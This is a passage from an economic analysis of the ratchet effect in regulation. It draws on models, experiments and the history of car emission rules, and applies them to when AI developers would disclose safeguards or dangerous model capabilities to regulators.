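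Kleit concludes that a government may need to be less "reasonable" if it wants firms to believe it. A bureau whose officials enforce a rule even when doing so causes harm is useful because firms expect enforcement and prepare for it. However, his model assumes that the standard is correct. Officials who write a rule for AI models years in advance may get it wrong, and a bureau that never gives way would then enforce the mistake. Firms could also more easily claim that the standard is wrong, since nobody could be sure that it isn't.

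### A threat that the government can keep

Kleit's firm is uncertain because it doesn't know who holds power. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* (Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, 1995) shows that a government can also create uncertainty deliberately. One of its examples is Klaus Töpfer, a German environment minister who threatened to force carmakers to take back the two million cars Germans scrapped each year. Carmakers, Volkswagen in particular, hurried to set up efficient ways of dismantling them.

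In one model, the government decides in each period whether to impose a strict standard or wait. If it waits, the firm decides whether to spend money on developing its own cleaner technology, and the attempt may fail. The government would most like to impose the standard on a firm that is ready, but it would rather impose it on an unprepared firm than never impose it.

Suppose a firm needs one more successful attempt to be ready for a standard. Each attempt costs 2.7 and succeeds half the time. The firm gains 4 if it is ready when the standard arrives and loses 4 if it isn't, and its discount factor is 0.9. Without any threat, an attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8, less than its cost, so the firm does nothing. If the government imposes the standard with probability 1/11 each period, the firm expects to lose 2 by remaining unprepared. An attempt is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × (4 + 2) = 2.7, exactly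 its cost, so the firm is willing to try.

The government's threat to regulate is credible because carrying it out leaves the government no worse off than waiting. Suppose it gains 2 from regulating an unprepared firm and 3 from regulating a prepared one. If the firm makes an attempt in about 44% of periods, the government does equally well by regulating now or waiting, so it is willing to choose between them at random. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné also show that the two sides would have no reason to renegotiate once the government had decided to regulate. As the firm gets closer to finishing, it has more to gain from continuing, so a smaller threat is enough and the government becomes more lenient.

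The firm tries less hard if the government cares more about the firm's success. If the government values a prepared firm at 4 instead of 3, it is more willing to wait, and the firm can reduce its attempts from 44% of periods to 22% before the government stops waiting. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné say that governments which show too openly how much they care about domestic competitiveness are "taken hostage".

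The threat in the model is a precise probability that the firm knows. Real governments announce dates that slip, as when Töpfer missed the 1993 deadline he had originally set for tougher rules.

### When success raises the standard

Kleit's government only ever relaxes its rule. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, lets the regulator move the standard in either direction after seeing what the firms have invented. His model has four stages:

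1. The regulator announces a standard that every firm will have to meet, such as a percentage cut in pollution per unit sold.
2. Each firm decides how much to spend on research that makes the standard cheaper to meet.
3. The regulator looks at the results and resets the standard at the level that is now best for society.
4. The firms learn the final standard and compete for customers.

In Puller's model, everyone has full information, including about the firms' costs. The ratchet effect still appears, because a firm that makes compliance cheaper gives the regulator a reason to demand more. The firm therefore holds back by never developing the ability to comply more cheaply, whereas the seamstress hid a speed she already had.

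In Puller's example, no customer will pay more than 1, and production costs nothing without regulation. If a monopolist does no research, the regulator settles on a 77% cut in pollution, which adds about 0.169 to the cost of each unit. If the monopolist does a moderate amount of research, 0.12 on Puller's scale, then by his formulas the regulator would raise the standard to about 88%, and each unit would cost about 0.174. The firm would have paid for research that left it with higher costs, so it does none.

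A regulator that can commit would set the standard at 90% and leave it there. The monopolist can no longer influence the standard, so research only makes it cheaper to meet, and the firm chooses the 0.12 level of research. Society then gets 98% of the largest possible gain from regulation, compared with 83% without commitment. The monopolist prefers a regulator that can't commit because, by the same formulas, its profit is about 0.173 without commitment and 0.162 with it.

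With two competing firms, the lack of commitment does little damage:

| | Cut in pollution | Innovation by each firm | Share of the possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, regulator can commit | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopolist, regulator can't commit | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two rivals, regulator can commit | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two rivals, regulator can't commit | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

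A stricter standard raises costs for both the innovating firm and its rival, but the rival lacks the new technology. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Neither firm can safely stop doing research, because the other could then innovate, push up the standard and take customers from it.

This depends on firms keeping their inventions to themselves. If a fifth of each firm's technology leaks to its rival, innovation in the example falls from 0.08 to 0.06. If three fifths leak, it falls to 0.02, and if four fifths leak, both firms stop innovating and the standard drops to 90%.

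Differences in firms' costs matter too. Kleit found that having more firms makes a rule easier to enforce only if their costs differ. In Puller's example, a modest difference discourages the better-placed firm from innovating, since the regulator softens the standard to keep the weaker firm competitive. When the difference is larger, the regulator accepts a very strict standard even though it drives the weaker firm out, and the better-placed firm innovates heavily to make that happen. The result is cleaner technology but also a monopoly. Over part of this range, firms innovate more under a regulator that can't commit than under one that can. When the weaker firm's costs are higher still, the regulator sets no standard.

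Puller warns that his results are sensitive to the equations he chose, and he doesn't try to generalise them. They also apply to standards, not taxes. If the regulator taxes pollution and lowers the tax when cleaning up gets cheaper, a firm that innovates gets a lower tax, but so do its rivals, so both effects reverse.

Some companies seem to have developed products that suited stricter rules and supported those rules. DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and supported the international agreement to phase out CFCs while smaller makers were far behind. Whirlpool designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules.

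Unocal, an oil company, told California's air regulator in 1991 that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, and the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with Unocal's research. Unocal didn't mention that it had applied for patents on the same formulas. It announced them in 1995, and courts later allowed it to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed them. The company had shared information that would lead to a stricter rule but withheld what would have warned its rivals. These cases are only suggestive, because a company that supports a rule may also think it is a good one. Puller calls for proper statistical tests.

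### When firms decide together

Rivalry between firms can't offset the ratchet effect if they act together. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao 1988) models rules meant to force an industry to develop new technology, under a regulator that can't fix the standard in advance. In Puller's summary, an industry that chooses its investment jointly invests too little if the regulator doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. Each firm can then point to the others' equally slow progress as evidence that the standard is out of reach.

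*Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) cites a description of a "cartel of silence" among engineers that prevented the government from tightening its rules. Puller thinks that joint research by an industry is less dangerous if members can also do their own research. When big American carmakers and oil refiners set up a joint project on cleaner petrol in 1989, Unocal took part but also did its own research, which gave it findings to show the regulator.

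The same issue could arise among AI developers. They have good reasons to share information about safety, but if they also agreed on which safeguards were feasible, a regulator could no longer learn from whichever developer had done better.

Breitscheidel and Gersbach propose a way to set the firms against each other again. They assume that a court couldn't verify whether a firm had really tried to innovate, so the regulator can't fine it for failing to. But the regulator can measure pollution and make a polluting firm pay a clean one. Suppose that investing costs each of two firms 5, and that if neither invests, the regulator settles for a mild tax that costs each of them 2. The regulator then adds a rule that if only one firm invests, the other must pay it 6. Ignoring any effect on prices, a firm whose rival doesn't invest gains 1 by investing and loses 2 by refusing. A firm whose rival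 does invest loses 5 by investing and 6 by refusing. Both therefore invest, although both would be better off if neither did.

This requires the government to commit only to the framework, not to a particular tax rate. Breitscheidel and Gersbach consider that realistic because a framework takes time to develop and then becomes law. Even in theory, at most one firm will invest if the firms sell identical goods and compete on price alone. The scheme also requires something the regulator can measure, like emissions, and there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is.

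Outside inventors can have a similar effect to rivals. *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries* (Heyes, 1995) models a regulator that must tighten the standard when better technology appears, but can commit to a delay before doing so. Suppose a firm pays 10 to meet the present standard. Better technology would reduce this to 6, but meeting the tightened standard would cost 11. If the regulator tightens the standard immediately, the firm loses by inventing the technology. If the regulator waits until halfway through the period, the firm pays 8.5 on average and gains 1.5 before subtracting the cost of its research.

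The firm has more reason to do its own research if an outside company might invent the technology first. Meeting the stricter standard would cost the firm 16 with the old technology and 11 with the new one, so an outsider that owned the new technology could charge the firm up to 5 for it. Having its own version is then worth 5 to the firm, even without a delay. Heyes finds that longer delays generally encourage research by the regulated firm and discourage it among outsiders, so the best delay depends on who is more likely to make the discovery.

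### Rules that bind everyone

In the cases so far, firms have wanted a rule either removed or designed to hurt someone else. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which every regulated company can gain from a rule. One company builds a general-purpose AI model and brings it to a certain level of safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer still. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

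In a simple version, revenue equals the final level of safety and the companies split it equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 for its work and keeps 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the model's creator, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly less than the companies were already achieving. The creator can then do nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone, which still earns the specialist a small profit of about 0.005. The creator's profit rises to 0.245, and the final product is less safe than it would have been with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, whenever the two companies share the revenue, some weak rule aimed only at the specialist has this effect.

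If the regulator instead requires the creator to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, each company adds 0.5. The final level of safety doubles to 1, and each company keeps 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, more than it earned before. A promise wouldn't have been enough, because once the creator had reached 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25. The specialist would then keep 0.3125 and the creator 0.125. The creator can predict this, so it wouldn't do the extra work. The rule gives each company a reason to trust the other, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why some firms openly ask for regulation. They found similar results in simulations that included performance as well as safety.

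The two companies in this model make one product together and don't compete, so the result doesn't show that rival laboratories would want a common rule. Rivals may have a similar problem, though, if each would take more care provided the others did too. The result also depends on customers paying for safety. Where the harm falls on other people, the companies would earn less from the extra work.

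The regulator in this model also never goes back on its rule. If it waived the specialist's requirement after the creator had reached 0.5, the specialist would stop at 0.75 and the creator would again be left with 0.125, less than it would earn with no rule. A creator that expected a waiver would therefore have good reason to oppose a rule it would otherwise support.

### Doing less and doing more

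When regulators are only weakly committed to their rules, firms do less if their progress raises the standard mainly for themselves. This applies to a monopolist, to firms that act together and to firms whose discoveries quickly spread to rivals. They also do less if being unprepared is likely to get them a softer rule, which is most likely when the government has the power to relax the rule, cares little about the next round of regulation or is known to put its domestic industry first.

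If a stricter rule would hurt a rival more than the firm that prompted it, the prospect of that rule makes the firm work harder on the technology needed to comply. This only works if the firm can keep its technology to itself and the regulator is willing to let a less prepared company struggle or leave the market. Firms also work harder when an outsider may invent the technology first, or when there is a real chance that the rule will arrive before they are prepared, even if nobody knows when.

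Several AI developers compete, and they probably differ in how easily they can afford safeguards, which favours doing more on safety. But developers often publish their safety methods, and a method that everyone can copy gives its inventor no advantage when officials require it. A government that fears losing its AI companies to foreign competitors would be open to the kind of pressure that Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné describe.

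Economic models of rivalry between firms give more reason to expect AI developers to be open about safeguards than about dangers. A company that shows it can cheaply prevent misuse of its model may hope that officials will require the same of its competitors. But if it reports a dangerous capability or an incident, it can expect officials to look first at its model. It then gains an advantage over its rivals only if the resulting rule covers them too and they find it harder to meet.

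## How much holding back has been found in experiments and in regulated industries?

A firm that successfully hides its ability looks the same as a less capable firm, so to measure the ratchet effect, a researcher has to know what the firm or worker could have done. Laboratory experimenters can find this out by assigning abilities or by observing similar people who have no reason to hold back. Researchers can do neither with a car industry, so the evidence on regulated firms is much weaker.

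### Renting a food stand

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2008), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran an experiment with 159 participants, mainly students from French engineering and business schools. Some played the owners of food stands, and others played talented workers who rented a stand. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two thirds of the workers. An owner didn't know which kind of worker they had and saw only whether the worker's output was high or low.

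The rent for the first week was 15. A talented worker earned 35 by producing a lot and 22.5 by producing little. The owner then set a rent of either 30 or 66 for the next two weeks. The computer always refused to pay 66, so the high rent would bring in only 22 on average, and an owner who had learned nothing did better to charge 30. But a talented worker would still gain by accepting 66, so one who produced a lot in the first week could expect to be charged 66 and earn 35 + 34 = 69 in total. One who produced little and then got the low rent would earn 22.5 + 70 = 92.5.

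Participants began with five rounds of the first week on its own, and talented workers chose low output in only 5 of 149 cases. In the two-stage game they chose it in 171 of 277 cases, or 62%. Low output was half of high output, so they produced about 31% less in the first week than they could have. They had good reason to hide their talent, since owners charged the high rent 92% of the time after seeing high output and 12% of the time after low output.

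Of the 14 talented workers, nine hid their ability almost every time after a few rounds. Four never hid it, apparently because they didn't understand why they should, and one chose more or less at random.

Charness and colleagues then added competition. When two owners competed for each worker, talented workers never hid their ability in 180 cases. Some owners still raised the rent on a worker who had produced a lot, but in 174 of the 180 cases the worker also had a low-rent offer. When two workers competed for each stand, talented workers hid their ability in 19 of 164 cases, and one person accounted for 11 of those. Here owners almost always raised the rent on workers they knew were talented, but the workers usually showed their ability anyway, probably because an owner who didn't know about it might rent the stand to somebody else.

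Competition on either side therefore almost eliminated hiding, but it had opposite effects on what talented workers earned. They averaged 80 per round without competition, 104 when owners competed for them and 44 when they competed for stands. (The last figure includes workers who got no stand.)

Charness and colleagues think that the option of moving to another tax jurisdiction should similarly encourage people to work harder. An AI developer could also use the option of moving to seek better terms from governments. But a government that attracted developers by asking less of them would learn more about their models and protect the public less. Competition for government contracts is a more useful parallel to competition among workers, because a developer that hides what its model can do may lose the work to a rival.

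### Students and managers

Earlier experiments found less hiding. In an experiment Ananish Chaudhuri published in 1998, most workers revealed their ability in the first period, and employers often didn't take advantage of it. Charness and colleagues suggest that the game was too complicated and that participants had no familiar story to help them make sense of it.

*Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems* (Cooper, Kagel and colleagues, 1999) reports experiments in China with students and with managers who had dealt with planners in their jobs. The participants moved gradually, but never completely, towards pooling, in which productive firms pass for unproductive ones. Multiplying the payments by five made people play more strategically from the start. Describing the game as one between planners and managers, instead of in neutral terms, made the managers play more strategically but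 hardly affected the students.

So people have to learn to hold back, and they learn faster when the stakes are high and the situation resembles their work. Experiments on students may therefore understate how much experienced people hold back. An AI developer that employs lawyers and policy staff to deal with governments is more like the Chinese managers than the French students.

### Filling envelopes

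In these experiments, participants only chose an output level on a screen. In Cardella and Depew's *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), people at Texas Tech University did real work, filling and sealing envelopes for the alumni association's fundraising appeal. Each person worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents per envelope in the first.

A baseline group of 42 people earned 20 cents in the second period too, whatever they had done in the first, so they had no reason to hold back. Their output therefore showed what people could do. They filled an average of 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.7 in the second, after some practice.

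Another 45 people learned before they started that anyone who filled more than 29 envelopes in the first period would earn only 10 cents per envelope in the second. About three quarters of the baseline group had filled more than 29. A person of average ability would earn about $6.92 + $4.47 = $11.39 by working at full speed in both periods, and about $5.80 + $8.94 = $14.74 by stopping at 29 in the first period and working at full speed in the second.

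In a third version, the experimenters judged people in groups of seven and cut everybody's rate if at least four of the seven went over 29. A fourth version used the same rule but let the group talk in private for three minutes first.

| Condition | People | Average output in first period | Filled 29 or fewer | Stopped at 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate never cut | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Cut for anyone who fills more than 29 | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
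| Cut for all seven if at least four do | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Same group rule, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

The individual target reduced average output by 15%. Under the group target, output was so close to the baseline that the difference could easily be chance. After talking, many people again stopped just short of the limit, but the fall in average output was less certain. Comparing whole sessions gave an 11% probability that a gap this large would arise by chance.

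Cardella and Depew attribute the group result to free-riding. A person of average ability who stops at 29 gives up 5.6 envelopes, or $1.12, in the first period. Avoiding the cut is worth $4.47 in the second. Ignoring the effort saved, holding back is worthwhile only if it has at least a one in four chance of changing the group's result. Under the individual target, that chance is 100%. In a group of seven, a person may expect that enough of the others will hold back anyway, or that too few will, and in either case their own restraint would make no difference.

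Talking doesn't change these payoffs. Nobody could see who kept to an agreement, because people worked behind screens and the experimenter counted the envelopes in private. But talking helped people understand what the group stood to lose and agree on what to do. Real workplaces often have stronger ways of enforcing such agreements. Cardella and Depew repeat a story from 1931 about a man fitting brass plates in a woodworking plant. His colleagues warned him that if the boss noticed his speed, they would all have to match it and the rates would be cut.

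Cardella and Depew found that people who restricted their output were also less productive in the second period, probably because they had practised less. If an AI developer tested a model less thoroughly to avoid finding a dangerous ability, the developer might likewise learn less about how to control it.

The experimenters announced the cut in advance and always carried it out, so the experiment doesn't test whether people believe a promise. The experimenters were like the planner in Weitzman's model, who tightens targets by a fixed rule. The owners in the food-stand experiment were free to choose the second rent, so they were closer to a regulator that can't commit.

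### Trees, teachers and bonuses

*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) directly studies the value of commitment in a Canadian tree-planting company. Planters earn a piece rate that rises with the difficulty of the terrain, so they gain if the company thinks the terrain is harder than it is. On some land, the company offered a trial rate and told planters it would raise the rate if their average productivity over a few days was below that on similar land where it had committed to the contract. Productivity was 20% to 40% lower without the commitment.

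This is a large effect among experienced workers doing their normal job, and output on the control terrain indicates how much they could have planted. The reduction was smaller when planters had less time left to benefit from a higher rate. This fits the two-period models, in which a firm hides less if it cares less about the future. Bellemare and Shearer take the finding as support for the idea that employers can limit the ratchet effect by changing workers often.

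Where researchers have no such comparison, the results are less clear. In 1999, Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck found little sign of the ratchet effect in contracts between American landowners and tenant farmers. Cardella and Depew suggest that the effect may not matter much in modern farming, or that the contracts didn't differ in ways that would have revealed it. They also describe a 2016 study by Hugh Macartney of teachers who could earn bonuses if their students beat certain targets. Student performance fell as one would expect if teachers were holding back to keep later targets low, though Macartney inferred the teachers' effort from the students' results.

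Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, study senior managers whose targets depend on past performance, and use a model to show that the usual statistical tests can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists. A good year is often partly luck, so a manager who has one will probably do worse the next year, just after the company has raised the target. In a careless test, the fall looks like a response to the target even if the manager worked equally hard in both years. Matejka and colleagues propose a new test that should do better, but many published findings rely on the older ones.

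### Thirty years of car exhausts

In 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhausts by 90% within about five years. It set limits that existing technology couldn't meet, to force the industry to develop something better (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004, *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price*). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the deadline by a year if carmakers had tried in good faith and still couldn't meet it. A carmaker could therefore gain time by trying and failing, or by only pretending to try.

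| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original date | Date the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

Even in 1981, the EPA let about a third of new petrol cars emit up to 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and small American manufacturers could get extra allowances for nitrogen oxides.

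But the industry also changed its cars substantially. The interim limits for 1975 cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by about half, and almost all carmakers met them by installing catalysts, which convert pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Carmakers introduced a more advanced version around 1981. Pollution controls added between $875 and $1,350 to the cost of a 1981 car, in 2002 prices, according to various estimates.

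There are hints that carmakers delayed deliberately. Chrysler was spending only 10% to 16% as much as General Motors or Ford on emissions research, and some people suspected it of stalling. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, notes that Chrysler's director of emission control gave a paper called "We've done the job—What's next?" Carmakers also tended to predict higher costs than they ended up paying, although regulators' predictions tended to be too low.

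None of this shows whether carmakers could have met the original dates. Chrysler was smaller than its rivals and had less to invest. Ford said at the time that a significant design change took 44 to 60 months, so a law passed in 1970 for cars of the 1975 model year left very little time even for a company that began at once. An honest company with a hard engineering problem and a company that was deliberately delaying would both have asked for more time. Chen and colleagues couldn't even isolate the effect of the rules on car prices, because oil shocks, recessions and new fuel-economy rules happened at the same time.

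The later history doesn't look much like a ratchet. Emission-control costs fell slightly between 1981 and 1994, but the federal limits stayed the same until the changes that Congress made in 1990 took effect. Carmakers kept the benefit of cheaper compliance for more than a decade, perhaps because changing the limits required a new law.

*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) describes a programme in the late 1990s under which carmakers could choose to meet limits tighter than the federal ones. They agreed because the EPA offered them stable rules and brought the federal and Californian requirements into line. In this case, a regulator that could offer more commitment got more from the firms.

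### What the patents show

Lee and colleagues used patent applications, expert interviews and industry records to study how carmakers responded to emission rules between 1970 and 1998. They conclude that the rules stimulated innovation and that American companies became more innovative relative to their foreign rivals. They also cite studies of power stations, where strict limits on sulphur dioxide led to better equipment for removing it from the smoke.

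The history of car emissions rules counts against the idea that firms facing a rule that may tighten will stop innovating. Before the federal rules, carmakers had voluntarily fitted one simple device to new cars in California in 1961 but had made little effort to develop others. Johnson describes how, in the 1980s, people became interested in emissions control as an engineering problem for its own sake, and how their work helped turn cars into computer-controlled machines, which nobody had expected in the 1970s.

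However, patents can't show how much firms held back. If a company filed 50 patents under a rule it expected the government to relax, but would have filed 80 under a firm rule, a researcher would see only the increase to 50, not the 30 missing patents. A company that wanted to hide how cheaply it could comply would also have a reason to delay filing, although it would risk losing the invention to a rival.

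### Fuel and batteries

Fuel economy regulation is a clearer example of relief. Congress had required each carmaker's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon from the 1985 model year. General Motors and Ford asked for a lower figure, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reduced it to 26 for the 1986 to 1988 models. Chrysler, the suspected laggard of the 1970s, had spent heavily to meet the original standard and objected. The decision helped the two less prepared companies and removed part of the advantage Chrysler had paid for.

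This is what Kleit's model predicts, but it doesn't prove that General Motors and Ford planned it. Petrol had become cheaper since Congress wrote the law, and many buyers wanted large cars again. The standard returned to 27.5 miles per gallon for the 1990 models.

California's Air Resources Board also set a schedule that it didn't keep. In 1990 it ordered the largest carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of the new cars they offered for sale in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. Carmakers argued that batteries weren't good enough, and in 1996 the board dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. It later let companies earn much of the required credit with hybrids and very clean petrol cars.

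The board might have been right about the batteries, but battery research depended partly on whether carmakers expected the board to enforce its schedule. The state of the technology in 1996 therefore can't show what they would have achieved under a schedule they believed in. In both cases, regulators relaxed ambitious standards, which gives firms a reason to expect relief next time. The cases don't show how much work the firms left undone because they expected relief.

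### From one worker's target to a rule for everyone

The measured effects are substantial where the target applies to the person who holds back. Output fell by 15% among the envelope fillers, about 31% among talented workers in the food-stand experiment, and 20% to 40% among the tree planters. Applying any of these percentages to a regulated industry would be a mistake.

A rule for a whole industry resembles the group target, since one firm's restraint may not affect the outcome. But regulators may require something of everybody once one firm has shown that it is possible, and they don't usually wait until most firms have. Suppose a developer finds a cheap safeguard, and each of its four rivals has an independent 30% chance of revealing something similar. The chance that all four stay silent is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so about three times out of four the developer would gain nothing by keeping quiet.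 If each rival had only a 5% chance, keeping quiet would work 81% of the time.

Holding back therefore depends on how many firms there are and what they expect of each other. A few developers that all expect silence could stay silent without any agreement, but one rival that spoke up would make silence pointless. Results from the groups that talked suggest that contact between firms makes silence easier to maintain. However, a rule that covers every firm also burdens rivals, and in Puller's model this can make a firm want to reveal more.

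Firms can also oppose a standard openly, which the participants in these experiments couldn't do. An envelope filler could only work faster or slower. Chrysler bought a full-page newspaper advertisement against the emission limits, and carmakers opposed them before Congress. A company that can get a rule delayed openly has less need to hide what it can do, so heavy lobbying may go together with little hiding. A researcher who looks only for hidden ability may therefore miss the main way an industry avoids a tougher standard.

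All the experiments concern people who hide how much they can produce, so they provide no estimate of how often a developer would hide how dangerous its model is.

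## When does a developer gain by keeping a capability to itself?

A developer can keep quiet about how cheaply it can protect a model, how dangerous the model is, or how little it has checked for danger.

The cost of safeguards is the kind of private information that ratchet models describe. A developer can hide this cost by not building a safeguard, or by building it and complaining about the expense, and no document shows the true cost.

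Dangerous abilities are different, because a developer that finds one has evidence that others can check. If its tests show that a model can break into a well-defended system, an official with access to the model can run the same tests. The developer can withhold such a result, but it can't easily lie about it.

A developer may also have nothing to report because it tested lightly. Even an inspector who read all its files wouldn't learn what harder testing would have found, because the developer doesn't know either.

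### A condition for speaking up

The condition below is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. It applies to a developer that has found a dangerous ability in its model and has no legal duty to report it.

If the developer discloses, it gains b now, for example from customers who want a more capable model. But the announcement raises the chance that the government will introduce a strict rule in the next period from q0 to q1, and the rule would cost the developer K. If the developer says nothing, outsiders find out anyway with probability d. It then pays a penalty F, which may be a fine, a lawsuit or lost trust, and the chance of the rule rises to q1 just as if it had disclosed. With a discount factor of δ:

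- Disclosure is worth b − δq1K.
- Silence is worth −dF − δ[dq1 + (1 − d)q0]K.

The developer does better to disclose when

b + dF ≥ δ(1 − d)(q1 − q0)K

The left side is the immediate gain from disclosing plus the expected penalty that disclosing avoids. The right side is the extra risk of a strict rule that the developer avoids by staying silent, counted only if nobody finds out.

Suppose the rule would cost the developer 100, disclosure raises the rule's chance from 0.2 to 0.6, the discount factor is 0.9, the benefit of disclosing is 5 and the penalty for being found out is 20. If outsiders would find out anyway with probability 0.3, disclosing gains the developer 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 but raises the expected cost of the rule by 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 = 25.2, so it stays silent. If that probability is 0.6, the gain is 17 and the added cost is 14.4, so it discloses.

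The developer switches from hiding the capability to disclosing it when the chance of discovery reaches about 55%. A higher chance makes the penalty more likely and also reduces what the developer can save by staying silent. If the chance stayed at 30%, the penalty would have to rise from 20 to more than 67 to make the developer disclose.

Officials may also treat a developer more harshly if they catch it hiding a capability than if it had come forward. If discovery raised the chance of the rule to 80% instead of 60%, the developer would disclose once the chance of discovery passed 42%.

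The same condition gives a different answer for a cheap safeguard. Outsiders will rarely find out that a developer could have protected its model cheaply, so d is close to zero and the penalty hardly matters. The developer then discloses that it can provide the safeguard if b is at least δ(q1 − q0)K, which with these numbers means K is below about 14. K may well be that low, since a rule requiring a safeguard costs little to a developer that can already provide it cheaply. The developer gains by staying silent if it expects officials to take the cheap safeguard as a sign that it can do much more, and to require that too.

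### When silence is itself bad news

So far, officials who hear nothing conclude nothing. Two papers from 1981 argue that a sensible audience wouldn't be so trusting.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later, but he can be vague. If he says that a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. He has no rivals in this example and will never see the buyers again, so neither competition nor concern for his reputation explains why he discloses it.

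Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for "games of persuasion", in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of his examples is a firm facing its regulator. The firm may withhold facts but can't misreport them. The regulator assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

Suppose five developers have models with danger scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and officials burden each developer in proportion to how dangerous they think its model is. If all five are silent, officials assume each has the average score of 50, so the developers with scores of 10 and 30 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 70, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 80, so the developer with 70 publishes. Only the developer with 90 is left, and officials can infer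 its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

In the condition above, suspicion raises q0, the chance of a strict rule after silence. With a 0.3 chance of discovery, the developer discloses once q0 is above about 0.43. Officials can therefore prompt disclosure without assuming the worst, as long as their suspicion makes the rule a little more than twice as likely as it would otherwise have been.

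### Hiding among firms that know nothing

Both proofs assume the audience knows there is information to withhold. Milgrom acknowledges this, since the buyer in his model can in effect verify a seller's claim to have reported everything he knows. Milgrom also suggests a version in which the buyer can't tell how much the seller knows, but doesn't work it out.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explain the mechanism the paper is known for. Some managers have no forecast and can't prove it, so investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Managers with no news are average, so a manager with bad news looks better by staying silent than by disclosing it.

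The effect on the five developers' game is large. Suppose danger scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and officials assume that a silent developer is as dangerous as the average silent developer. If half of all developers have no test results, a developer that does have them discloses any score below about 59 and hides anything higher. The silent group consists of untested developers, whose average is 50, and developers hiding their scores, whose average is 79. Together they average 59, so officials treat a silent developer with a score of 90 as if it had 59.

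| Share of developers with no results | Scores that developers with results hide |
|---|---|
| 0% | none |
| 1% | above 91 |
| 10% | above 76 |
| 50% | above 59 |
| 90% | above 51 |

Even if only one developer in a hundred has nothing to report, developers hide the most dangerous 9% of the models they have tested, which are the models a regulator would care about most.

Smith also proves that when results follow a bell curve, the share of firms that disclose doesn't depend on the average or spread of those results. If this holds for AI, officials who learn that models in general have become more dangerous shouldn't expect developers to report more often for that reason alone.

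Smith thinks Dye's explanation suits drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders can't predict, better than company earnings, which managers obviously know something about. AI resembles both cases. Nobody would believe that a large developer had run no tests on its best model, but outsiders can't tell whether it has tested for a particular ability or finished those tests.

Firms may also stay silent when everybody knows that they have information, if disclosing it would itself harm them. A developer's report might, for example, help attackers or give rivals a useful hint. On the same scale of 0 to 100, suppose that publishing a result does a developer as much harm as 10 extra points of danger. Developers with scores above 80 then stay silent, even if officials know that all of them have run the tests.

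Another difficulty for unravelling is that it starts with the firm that has the best news, and an AI developer may struggle to prove that its model is safe. Grossman assumes that buyers can check a seller's claims, as they can count apples or weigh a diamond, and contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A developer can prove that its model has a dangerous ability by demonstrating it, but it can't easily prove that the ability is absent, since more skilful testers might bring it out. "Our model is safe" is therefore closer to the doctor's claim. If the safest developers can't set themselves apart, officials have little reason to suspect the silent ones in particular.

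Grossman suggests that a warranty can take the place of disclosure when buyers can't check quality. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can see when it breaks down, and will suspect that a seller who won't fully guarantee it against breakdowns is hiding poor quality. A developer could similarly promise to pay for damage that its model causes. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas the damage from an AI model also depends on who uses it and how well the victims have protected themselves.

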